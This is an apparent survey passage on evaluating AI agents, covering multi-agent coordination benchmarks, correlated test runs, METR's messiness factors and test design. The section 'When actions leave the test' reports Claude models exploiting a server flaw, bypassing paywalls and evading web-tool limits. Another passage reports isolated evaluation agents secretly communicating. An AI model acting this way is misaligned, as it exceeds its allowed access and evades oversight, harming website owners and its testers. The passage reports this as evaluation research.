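Each agent has to choose its actions based on its own observations. A single agent in a partly hidden world can summarize its past in a belief state, but when other agents act too, it also has to consider what they have seen, because that determines what they will do. Suppose the parcel is in A or C, and robot 1 checks A while robot 2 checks C. If robot 1 finds A empty, it knows that robot 2 has found the parcel and can stop without any message. If the parcel could also be in a third place, robot 1 could no longer infer this, and the robots would have to meet or send messages.

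### Why not treat the other agent as noise?

A planner can use past frequencies as probabilities for the slipping gripper, but this can fail for the second robot, which may change its behavior in response to the plan. Suppose robot 1 has to leave a parcel overnight in A or C, and an opponent searches one of the two rooms and takes what it finds. So far the opponent has searched A on 70% of nights. If that frequency were fixed, the best plan would be to leave the parcel in C every night, where it would be safe 70% of the time. But an opponent that notices the pattern will search C every night and always take the parcel. Tossing a fair coin each night to choose the room keeps the parcel safe half the time whatever the opponent does, and no other plan guarantees as much.

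A success rate against an opponent means little unless the tester specifies the opponent. Teammates also respond to an agent's actions. If robot 2 gives way whenever robot 1 approaches a door, a tester who relies on runs in which robot 1 hung back will overestimate how often robot 2 gets in the way.

The other agent can be treated as part of the environment if it follows a fixed rule. If the rule depends only on the current state, the transition function can include the other agent's choices. If the rule also uses memory, that memory becomes part of the hidden state. A simulated customer run by an unchanging language model follows such a rule. Its replies depend on what the tested agent writes, so independent noise would be a poor model of them, but it doesn't adapt to the tested agent from one conversation to the next.

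### What should two agents achieve together?

Two agents are each writing half of a program. The halves can exchange data as a list or a dictionary, and nothing in the task favours either format. If each agent chooses independently with equal probability, they agree half the time. When they disagree, neither has made a mistake, and thinking longer wouldn't have helped. Three agents would all agree 25% of the time, and two agents with three such choices to make would agree on all of them 12.5% of the time.

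Agents agree more often when they share habits. If each agent picks lists 90% of the time, they agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. Two copies of the same model may well share such habits.

Even perfectly coordinated agents can fail because they lack skill. If two agents each do their half of a task correctly 90% of the time, and their failures are independent, both halves are right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. A joint score of 81% is therefore no sign of a coordination problem, but if the score is 60%, poor coordination could account for the 21-point gap.

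The product of the two agents' success rates is only an estimate of how often both succeed, because the same tasks may be hard for both. If each agent gets its half right 90% of the time, both halves are right in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how the failures overlap. At 60% each, the product is 36%, but the true figure could be from 20% to 60%.

Testers can avoid this problem by comparing the pair's score with a single-agent reference, the score of one agent given the whole task. However, the single agent also has all the information, so the difference between the scores combines the effects of missing information and failure to coordinate. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, tried to separate these two causes using 51 programming tasks. Either one agent wrote a whole class (a bundle of functions that share data), or two agents each wrote half of the functions. The pair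 could not see the code that sets up the shared data.

With full documentation, code written by one agent passed 89% of the tests, and code written by the pair passed 58%. When agents had only the functions' names and inputs, these figures fell to 56% and 25%. In a further comparison that varied whether agents could see the set-up code, Chacón Sartori attributed 16 points to coordination and 11 to missing information.

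We can infer little about ordinary teams from the size of these effects. One agent had instructions always to use lists and the other always to use dictionaries, so they started out less likely to match than if each had chosen at random. The agents were also older Claude models. A third agent that received both halves and the full documentation brought the pass rate back to 89%, but this setup is close to giving one agent the whole task.

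### A phone in the customer's hands

Barres and colleagues' tau2-bench includes a telecom part in which the agent and the customer both change the world. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records, including one that enables roaming on a line. The customer, played by GPT-4.1, has 30 tools for a simulated phone, including one that switches airplane mode on or off. The agent learns about the phone only from the customer's messages. A program builds the tasks by combining faults that have known repairs, and checks the state at the end, so no language model has to judge the result. The standard set has 114 tasks.

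In the solo version, the agent operates everything itself, including the phone. When working with a customer, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks and o4-mini solved 42%. Alone, they scored 18 and 25 points higher, respectively. The solo agent also receives a ticket that summarises the problem and the criteria for success, whereas an agent working with a customer has to ask what is wrong. Part of the gap may come from this missing information rather than from the difficulty of guiding someone.

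Task length was also an obstacle. On tasks that needed more than seven actions, both models scored close to zero with a customer, and working alone raised their scores by less than 20 points, compared with 30–40 points on short tasks.

The conference summary of *τ²-Bench* still gives 34–49% as the range for the best assistants, but newer models do far better. According to *XYEval* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97.4% of the telecom tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 93.0% and GPT-5.5 87.7%. Gemini could therefore gain at most 2.6 points by operating the phone itself. The large gap of 2025 applied to the models tested then, and the best current models score too high for this test to show a similar one.

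*XYEval* also makes the customers suggest wrong solutions. In the telecom tasks, Gemini's score fell only to 94.7%, and Claude solved two more tasks than before. In the airline part of the benchmark, where only the agent has tools, Gemini fell from 84% to 44% and Claude from 86% to 64%. A high score with cooperative customers therefore doesn't show that an agent can handle customers who suggest wrong solutions.

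Old and new scores are not strictly comparable because Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, corrected errors in the telecom, retail and airline tasks when it released *τ³-Bench* in 2026. The choice of model to play the customer matters even more. *Rufus-Air* (2026) changed only that model, and one agent's score on the retail tasks rose from 57.0% to 80.7%, although the ranking of the agents changed much less.

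Success rates also differ between human and simulated customers. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports a success rate of 61% with human users, 40% when Llama 3.1 8B played the customer and 70% when GPT 5.4 Mini did. Barres and colleagues checked 50 telecom conversations by hand and found that the simulated customer had made the task impossible in three of them, so some failures counted against the agent in a two-actor test are caused by the other actor.

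### Two programmers, one codebase

Unlike a customer who follows instructions, a colleague also makes decisions. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks in which each agent has to add a different feature to the same program. A single solution with both features exists, but in 77.3% of tasks the separate reference solutions for each feature make conflicting changes to the code. The agents work on separate copies of the program and can send each other messages, which arrive immediately. An evaluation program then merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and runs the tests for both features.

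Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, while a single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often. The total work was the same, so skill alone can't easily explain the difference.

Removing the message tool made no significant difference to success, although the agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Messages did reduce conflicting edits. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and in 51.5% of other runs. But agreeing on who edits which lines is not enough to succeed. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but failed because they never discussed which values their code should use.

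Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing and its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised.

In a small experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. There is no single-agent score for these tasks, so the figures don't show how much of the loss comes from coordination. If each extra agent added its own feature, success would fall even without coordination problems, because more features would have to work. If agents had equal and independent chances of success, the two-agent rate would imply 82.8% per agent, which gives 56.8% for three agents and 47.1% for four. The observed rates are about 10 and 17 points lower.

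If every pair of agents had to reach a separate agreement, success would fall to 32% with three agents (three pairs) and 10% with four (six pairs). The actual figures lie between the predictions of these two simple models, but they are imprecise. None of the three actual percentages corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 46, so the teams of different sizes may not all have attempted the same tasks.

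### Requests from different people

Khatua and colleagues told their agents that they were teammates. But in a large company, two people may send agents to work on the same code without knowing of each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with a benchmark called ParallACT, which has 155 tasks from 11 real software projects. The researchers wrote 27 tasks by hand, and GPT-5.6 Sol generated the other 128.

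In the 85 "contradictory" tasks, both requests require changes to the same piece of code. For example, one person wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants an option to sort it in descending order. Despite the name, a program can always satisfy both people, but each agent may replace the same line with a version that ignores the other's request. In the 70 "complementary" tasks, the two parts have to fit together. They don't if, for example, one agent writes a function that returns a list and the other writes code that expects a dictionary.

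Automatic checks ensure that agents can't succeed by accident. For each contradictory task, the two separate reference solutions must fail when a program merges them. For each complementary task, each solution must fail the test on its own.

The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the final program satisfied both requests. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. The other columns are averages over six set-ups with open-weight models, which attempted all 155 tasks.

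| Arrangement | Claude, contradictory | Claude, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Two at once, aware but unable to communicate | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| Two at once, messages in a shared file | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| Two at once, inboxes and fixed points for agreement | 32 | 77 | 28 | 64 |
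| Two at once, with messages and each other's requests | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |
| One after the other | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |

An agent that doesn't know about the other request can't take it into account, and neither could a careful human programmer, so the fall from 62% to 16% is not in itself evidence of poor teamwork.

The arrangements that let agents communicate are a better test of coordination. On contradictory tasks, the best of them recovered 16 of the 46 points Claude had lost, and the shared file recovered 4. On complementary tasks, the best version recovered 20 of 29 points, but the size of this gain is uncertain because there were only 35 tasks. Communicating also cost more, with the inbox version using 2.23 times as many price-weighted tokens as a single agent on contradictory tasks.

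Lack of skill explains little of the gap. A single Claude agent that could run the tests while it worked solved 98% of the contradictory tasks, while two agents that could each run the tests for their own request solved 38%. When two agents worked on contradictory tasks at once, 58% of failures were cases where both halves passed their own tests but no merged version passed all of them. If the same share applies to the failures of agents unaware of each other, both halves worked in about 16% + 0.58 × 84% = 65% of their attempts, close to the single agent's 62%.

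Claude's messages were mostly relevant. In contradictory tasks, 88% of conversations dealt with the disputed code and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But about a third of all messages were never read, and only 21–23% were read before the recipient started editing, because agents checked for messages mainly at the beginning and end of their turn. Some pairs agreed on a correct design but failed because each agent left the merging to the other.

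Telling each agent what the other agent's user wanted helped much more. In 85% of those conversations on contradictory tasks, the agents decided who would be responsible for the disputed code. Runs with such a decision succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. In 15% of conversations, one agent did everything and the other withdrew, which made it a single-agent task again.

Agents working one after the other were nearly as successful, and cost hardly more than agents working at the same time without contact. The second agent needs no messages because it can read the first one's code. But each agent has to wait its turn, so the last of a hundred would wait for 99 others. A later agent may also undo earlier work. When agents could see who had changed what, they overwrote the previous agent's code in 30% of hand-overs, compared with 15% when they couldn't, often because they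 mistook it for a failed attempt at their own task.

Mediratta and colleagues selected tasks that require coordination, so their results don't show how often agents get in each other's way in ordinary projects.

### When do teams do better?

A team's most obvious advantage is speed. If one parcel is in A and another in C, a single robot that starts in B needs eight steps to bring both to B, while two robots finish in four. *CooperBench* and ParallACT don't score elapsed time, so a pair that matched one agent's results in half the time would score no higher.

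Teams can also be more successful. Mediratta and colleagues mention that large teams of agents have worked well in the search for mathematical proofs. They also cite a 2026 study by Yubin Kim and others, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, which compared 260 combinations of models and team structures on six benchmarks. Whether collaboration helped depended on the task's structure, and the benefit could shrink as individual agents became more capable.

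Brafman and Domshlak's distinction between private and public facts offers one explanation for why results differ between tasks. Once agents have agreed on the exact statement of an intermediate result, one of them can prove it without telling the others how, so almost all of the work is private. In ParallACT's contradictory tasks, both agents need the same lines of code, so the decisive part is public. The benchmarks with large losses were deliberately built around tasks like these, so their results don't conflict with successes on work that agents can easily divide.

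Central planning reduces the loss too. In one of ParallACT's arrangements, a Claude agent saw both requests and gave each to a separate helper. This arrangement solved 58% of contradictory tasks and 77% of complementary ones, compared with 62% and 86% for the single agent. Two agents without contact fell much further short of the single agent.

### Are the test runs themselves separate?

In all these benchmarks, the designers decide how many agents take part. A tester who runs a single-agent task a thousand times also assumes that the thousand agents are independent of one another. This assumption is about the evaluation, and none of the standard lists of assumptions for planning tasks includes it.

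The single-agent assumption can fail even when agents are supposed to be isolated. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined an OpenAI evaluation with this design in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated. Some took part in experiments that risked failing their own task to give the others information.

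Communication of this kind changes what an average score measures. Suppose an agent working alone solves a task 20% of the time. If ten agents attempt it and any solution reaches all of them, the whole group succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%. A tester who believes the runs are separate will mistake this for the success rate of a single agent. If an agent gives up its own task to help the others, its score will understate its ability.

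The error margin is wrong as well. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each connected group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. The table applies this to 1,000 runs with a success rate of 50% and a correlation of only 0.1.

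| Connections between the runs | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| Groups of ten | 1.9 | 526 | 2.2 points |
| All in one group | 100.9 | 10 | 15.9 points |

In the last row, more runs would hardly help, because a group of any size gives no more information than 1/ρ = 10 independent agents. If the agents' results are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as a single observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes this point about groups of related test questions.

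Evaluators usually account for chance by repeating each task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and they recommend several independent runs per task. But repetition can make an agent look more reliable than it is if the runs share information. For example, if an agent succeeds 80% of the time and three of its four runs copy the result of the first, its chance of passing all four (pass^4) is 80% instead of 41%.

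Runs can also affect one another without messages if one starts from the state that another left behind. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory for testing robots, is designed so that each job begins where the last one ended. It recommends treating a whole sequence of jobs as one observation, or accounting for the dependence between jobs. The same rule applies to agents that communicate, if the tester knows which ones were in contact. If they all were, the evaluation contains only one observation, and the tester has to repeat it with separate agents.

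## Does a score earned under the assumptions predict performance without them?

Mathematics gives part of the answer for an ideal agent, one that always follows the best policy available to it. For real agents, the evidence so far suggests that scores on simple planning tests separate strong models from weak ones but do not reliably rank models of similar strength.

### Bounds for an ideal agent

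An ideal agent never does worse by seeing more. A robot that sees all three rooms can copy any policy written for a robot that sees only the room it is in, so it can succeed at least as often. The best score on the fully observable version is therefore an upper limit for the version with hidden facts. Suppose the parcel is in A with probability 0.7 and in C with probability 0.3, and the robot may take five actions. A robot that knows the location always delivers the parcel. One that has to search delivers it at most 70% of the time, because it needs six actions if its first guess is wrong. With six actions allowed, both always succeed.

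A similar limit applies when outcomes are uncertain. A planner that could choose how each action turns out could use any successful run on the real task as its plan, so its shortest plan is never longer than the average successful run. If a gripper slips harmlessly one time in five, for example, this planner needs four steps and the real robot needs 4.25 on average. If even this planner finds no plan, no policy has any chance of success.

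Designers often make a task deterministic in a simpler way, and the limit can then be wrong. If they keep only the most likely outcome of each action, a gripper that slips 60% of the time never holds anything, so the task looks unsolvable, although a robot that keeps trying will succeed. If they assume that every action works, they miss failures that help. Suppose the gripper slips 20% of the time, and a slip knocks the parcel from A through the door into B, its destination. The delivery then takes two steps after a slip and four otherwise, so the average is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 steps, fewer than the four a perfect gripper needs.

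An agent can also score higher than it does on the classical version if the world changes on its own or contains other agents. An outside event can open a door as well as close one, and a second robot can share the work.

### Real agents can break the order

These limits compare the best possible policies, so they don't predict which of two real agents will do better, or even whether one agent will do worse with less information. Suppose a model chooses the right action 95% of the time and a task needs 20 steps. If it writes the whole plan in advance with every fact in the prompt, 0.95²⁰ = 36% of its plans are valid. Suppose instead that some facts are hidden, but the model acts one step at a time and can find them on the way. If the environment rejects each wrong action harmlessly and the model gets a second try, it completes a step 99.75% of the time and the whole task 95% of the time.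 The model scores far higher despite starting with less information because feedback lets it correct its mistakes. The limits don't reflect this benefit because an ideal agent makes no such mistakes.

A strong planner can also lose its advantage when tasks are timed. GPT-5 led in most of Gaia2's conditions, but at high effort it completed none of the timed tasks. Froger and colleagues found that this was because its long reasoning used up simulated time.

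A change that makes a task harder for people can make it easier for a model. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe a task of finding a fact in a collection of files. In a second version, they named the folders with random numbers, gave the files names such as "final", and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. Human testers then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", so o1 often searched for that phrase, found nothing because the file used "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. There were only about a hundred runs, and if they were split evenly between the versions, the 16-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points and could be due to chance.

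### Do rankings carry over?

Sun and colleagues gave 12 models the same 300 samples twice, once as a complete-plan test and once as a next-action test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

| Model | Complete plan | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5 | 80.0 | 87.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.3 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32.7 | 74.3 |
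| GPT-4o | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 26.0 | 75.0 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 11.7 | 60.3 |

Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between complete-plan and next-action scores was 0.928, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, but this mostly reflects the large gap between the strongest and weakest models. The top three models rank in a different order on the two tests, and four models that score 26.0% to 32.7% on complete plans are almost level on next actions, at 73.7% to 75.0%. The difference between a model's two scores also varies widely. It averages 33.9 points, but is 5.3 for Gemini 3 Pro and 53.0 for Qwen3-VL-30B.

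Some of the agreement comes from the design, since both tests use the same tasks, rely on a language model as judge and execute nothing. The two scores may also not be on the same scale. GPT-5 scored 80.0% on complete plans but only 67.3% on predicting the next three actions. A complete plan usually contains far more than three actions, so the judge probably applies a looser standard to it.

Sun and colleagues also ran a more useful experiment, in which three models wrote and executed plans for 200 tasks from tau2-bench and 200 from ToolSandbox, another interactive test of tool use. In a separate run, each model revised its original plans once after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro and executed the new versions.

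| Benchmark | Model | Correct plans, before and after (%) | Execution score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | GPT-4o | 61.5 → 84.5 | 79.2 → 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.5 → 88.0 | 79.1 → 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5 → 92.0 | 86.0 → 89.4 |
| tau2-bench | GPT-4o | 35.0 → 65.5 | 56 → 63 |
| tau2-bench | Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5 → 62.5 | 58 → 61 |
| tau2-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0 → 83.5 | 62 → 69 |

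In all six cases, better plans went with better execution by the same model, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between different models. But the share of correct plans rose by 24.5 points on average, while the execution scores, both on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by only 5. Plan quality therefore seems to matter in interactive tasks, but much of the result depends on other factors. The critic was a stronger model than the three it advised, so its comments may have helped in ways that the plan score doesn't measure.

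Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four models, which kept the same ranking when they moved from direct offline planning to acting online with ReAct, although all four scored lower. Four models would keep their order by chance one time in 24. In STT-Arena, four models changed rank when the researchers removed the disruptive events. Rankings seem more likely to hold when the format changes than when the task adds a demand, such as acting quickly or changing plans, but this evidence comes from few models and few comparisons.

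### METR's messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues mainly measure a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They also test whether models do worse on tasks that resemble messy real work. Two contractors and a researcher checked METR's longer tasks for 16 "messiness" factors, several of which correspond to dropping one of the three assumptions.

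| Dropped assumption | Factor | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Full observability | Information seeking | The agent has to gather facts that it couldn't know in advance. |
| Static world | Dynamic environment | The environment changes in important ways even if the agent does nothing. |
| One action at a time, single agent | Real-time coordination | The agent has to coordinate with others or manage several processes at once. |
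| Single agent | Exploited weaknesses | Another agent or program takes advantage of poor choices. |
| Determinism (in part) | Difficult counterfactuals | It is hard to tell whether the agent's action or something else caused an effect. |

Another factor, irreversible mistakes, concerns dead ends. It applies if a fairly weak human worker would have more than a 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of the work that permanently lowers the achievable score. Other factors, such as a lack of automatic scoring, have little to do with the four assumptions.

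A task's messiness score is the number of messiness factors that apply to it. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. To separate messiness from length, they predicted each task's success rate from its length and compared the prediction with the actual rate. Each additional factor lowered success by about 8.1 percentage points, so a task with a score of 8 would have a success rate about 39 points lower than an average task of the same length. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain (R² = 0.251).

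Success rates on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025, for both messy and clean tasks. Improvement on clean tasks thus predicted improvement on messier ones well, even though scores on clean tasks overstated performance on messier ones.

We can't tell from this evidence which assumption matters, because the analysis adds all the factors together. According to the paper, no task requires cooperating or competing with other agents, so the single-agent assumption went almost untested. The researchers also chose factors that they expected to be difficult for the models of the time, and they warn that the relationship may be weaker for much older or newer models.

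Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's main result should have been that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those tasks are also longer, so messiness accounts for only part of the low scores. The objection is still fair for anyone who wants to know whether a model can do a particular job, since that depends on the model's current success rate, not on the trend.

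METR (2026) wrote in a March note that the choice of tasks, including how messy they are, is probably the most important source of uncertainty in its results, which rest on about 230 tasks. In a January note, METR (2026) wrote that all the tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months require collaboration.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The update includes some tasks that need judgement as well as tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The judgement tasks drop a different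 classical assumption, that success means reaching one of a given set of states. They are a further reason not to extrapolate from checkable tasks, but they don't measure the effect of chance, hidden facts, time or other agents.

### Are simple tests still worth running?

The best argument for classical tests is exact checking, but that requires only a formal model of the task, which doesn't have to be classical. A validator checks every step, whereas a program that looks only at the final state can pass an agent that broke a rule along the way, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out. A simulator can check each action just as strictly when a gripper slips or a parcel's location is hidden. The only drawback is that the tester can no longer judge the agent from one run.

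Classical tests also rule out bad luck and hidden facts as causes of failure, which helps developers fix planning errors. This is less useful if most failures in actual use come from outdated information or unnoticed errors, which the tests exclude.

New tasks are also easy to make. A program can generate a thousand arrangements of blocks that no model has seen, and search can find the shortest plans for the smaller ones. For everyday requests, someone first has to write the formal rules, which takes a lot of work. Once the rules exist, adding a 20% chance of slipping takes almost no extra work, so ease is no reason to stop at the classical version.

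Critics can object that these tests reward agents for acting without checking first. If the prompt contains the whole state, an agent that never checks anything loses nothing. Kwa and colleagues saw the same habit do harm. Agents that could read software documentation typically guessed the commands first and read it only after an error. When a file had an unknown encoding, they tried one encoding after another and never ran the standard command that identifies it.

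The online tests of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they penalise an agent that tracks the state badly and doesn't check it. But an agent that tracks the state perfectly never needs to check it, so these tests can't show whether it would check when it had to.

Omitting any test of recovery is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues attributed more than a third of 31 failed GPT-4 runs to repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of 32 failed o1 runs. A test in which agents only submit complete plans would miss this improvement. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest having a validator intercept inapplicable actions before they take effect, so that the agent can try something else. They leave open whether agents would then recover. Adding the validator would test recovery from the agent's own errors while keeping the task classical, but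 it would not test recovery from a failing gripper.

### When actions leave the test

Planning tests also assume that an agent's actions affect only the test. Textbook lists of assumptions omit this one because it is always true in PDDL, where executing an action just changes a list of facts. The assumption can fail when an agent has a web browser.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases of its Claude models acting on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It stopped live web access for its internal evaluations,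 according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes earlier incidents in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

Such actions can make a score meaningless as well as cause harm. Suppose an agent with no money has to find a figure that is available only for a fee. In a formal version of the task, the right answer is that no plan exists. On a real website, the agent may be able to get around the payment page, and a checker that checks only for the figure will count this violation as a success. A submitted form also remains after the test ends, and the tester can't reset the website, so the next run may start from a different state.

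### Dropping one assumption at a time

A researcher can test how well scores earned under the four assumptions predict performance without them by keeping the same base tasks and dropping the assumptions one at a time and in combination. The assumptions are certain outcomes, full visibility, a static world with one action at a time, and a single agent. Each can hold or fail, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of each task, from one that keeps all four assumptions to one that drops them all.

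Pairs of changes matter because two changes together can lower even an ideal agent's score by more than their separate effects suggest. Suppose the robot has six actions, the gripper slips harmlessly 20% of the time, and the parcel is in A with probability 0.7 and in C otherwise. If the parcel is in C, a robot that tries A first has no spare action for a slip, so its chance of success with both changes is 0.7 × 0.992 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 93.4%. The table compares the best possible scores with those of an invented agent.

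| Version | Best possible (%) | Invented agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 | 90 |
| Slipping gripper | 99.2 | 84 |
| Hidden parcel | 100 | 81 |
| Both | 93.4 | 60 |

Separately, the two changes lower the agent's score by 6 and 9 points, so adding the losses predicts a score of 75% with both. The agent scores 60%, which is 15 points lower. The best possible policy also falls short of the score predicted this way, but by only 5.8 points, so the task explains some of the agent's extra loss but not all of it. For a real agent, one possible reason for the rest is that a failed pick-up is hard to interpret when the parcel may also be somewhere else.

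Every version of the task should have the same interface. If the agent acts online when the parcel is hidden, it should also act online in the base version. Otherwise the difference in scores includes the effect of feedback.

A control version that changes the task but keeps every assumption is also useful. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools to tasks that required a complete plan, GPT-5's score fell by 22.0 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 7.3. A researcher who added a second agent and several tools at once might blame the second agent for a loss that the tools alone caused.

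Existing benchmarks implement parts of this design. ParallACT gives the same pair of requests to one agent or to two. Gaia2 adds noise or other agents to the same 160 scenarios, and needs no new reference answers because its checker compares changes to the apps rather than exact tool calls. Froger and colleagues also tried scenarios that combined three or more abilities, but found them unnatural and hard to interpret. Combining at most two changes at a time would leave 11 versions.

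### How many tasks does this take?

If a version has 100 independent tasks and the agent solves about half, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 points. The difference between two scores has a standard error of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points, so a difference of less than about 14 points is indistinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level. A researcher who compares ten versions with the base should expect some false alarms, and a standard correction raises the threshold to about 20 points.

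Using the same 100 tasks in both versions makes smaller differences detectable, because only tasks with different results count. Suppose the agent's results differ on 20 tasks. If the dropped assumption made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to be solved in either version. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so a difference of 10 points is now enough to be significant at the 5% level. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues use this method, called the McNemar test. When they switched GPT-4o from direct prompting to chain of thought, it solved nine tasks it had failed before and failed one it had solved, which gives a probability of 0.02 before correction for the number of comparisons.

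If the environment is random, each task needs several runs, and all agents should face the same random events. Running 100 tasks five times in each of 11 versions takes 5,500 runs per agent. More runs give a better estimate for those 100 tasks but don't replace a wider choice of tasks. Measuring very high reliability takes even more tasks, since an agent with a 1% failure rate would still pass 300 independent tasks in a row about 5% of the time. METR estimated in a January note that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of the tasks themselves.

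### What a report should declare

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend reporting how attempts fail, whether the agent works offline or online, how it handles tasks with no solution, and what it costs. Li and colleagues offer standard terms for observability, randomness and the number of agents. To let readers judge how far a score might carry over, a report on a planning test should state:

- whether actions can fail, how often, and whether the agent can undo a failure;
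- what the agent can see, and what it costs to look;
- what changes without the agent, and whether thinking takes time;
- who else acts, which model plays them, and whether separate runs can affect one another;
- whether the agent works offline or online, how many calls it gets, and what happens after an inapplicable action;
- the best possible score for an agent with the same information, and how many tasks have no solution;
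- the number of tasks and of runs per task, and whether different versions share tasks;
- how the failed attempts ended, and what all the attempts cost;
- what the agent could reach outside the test, and how the testers checked.
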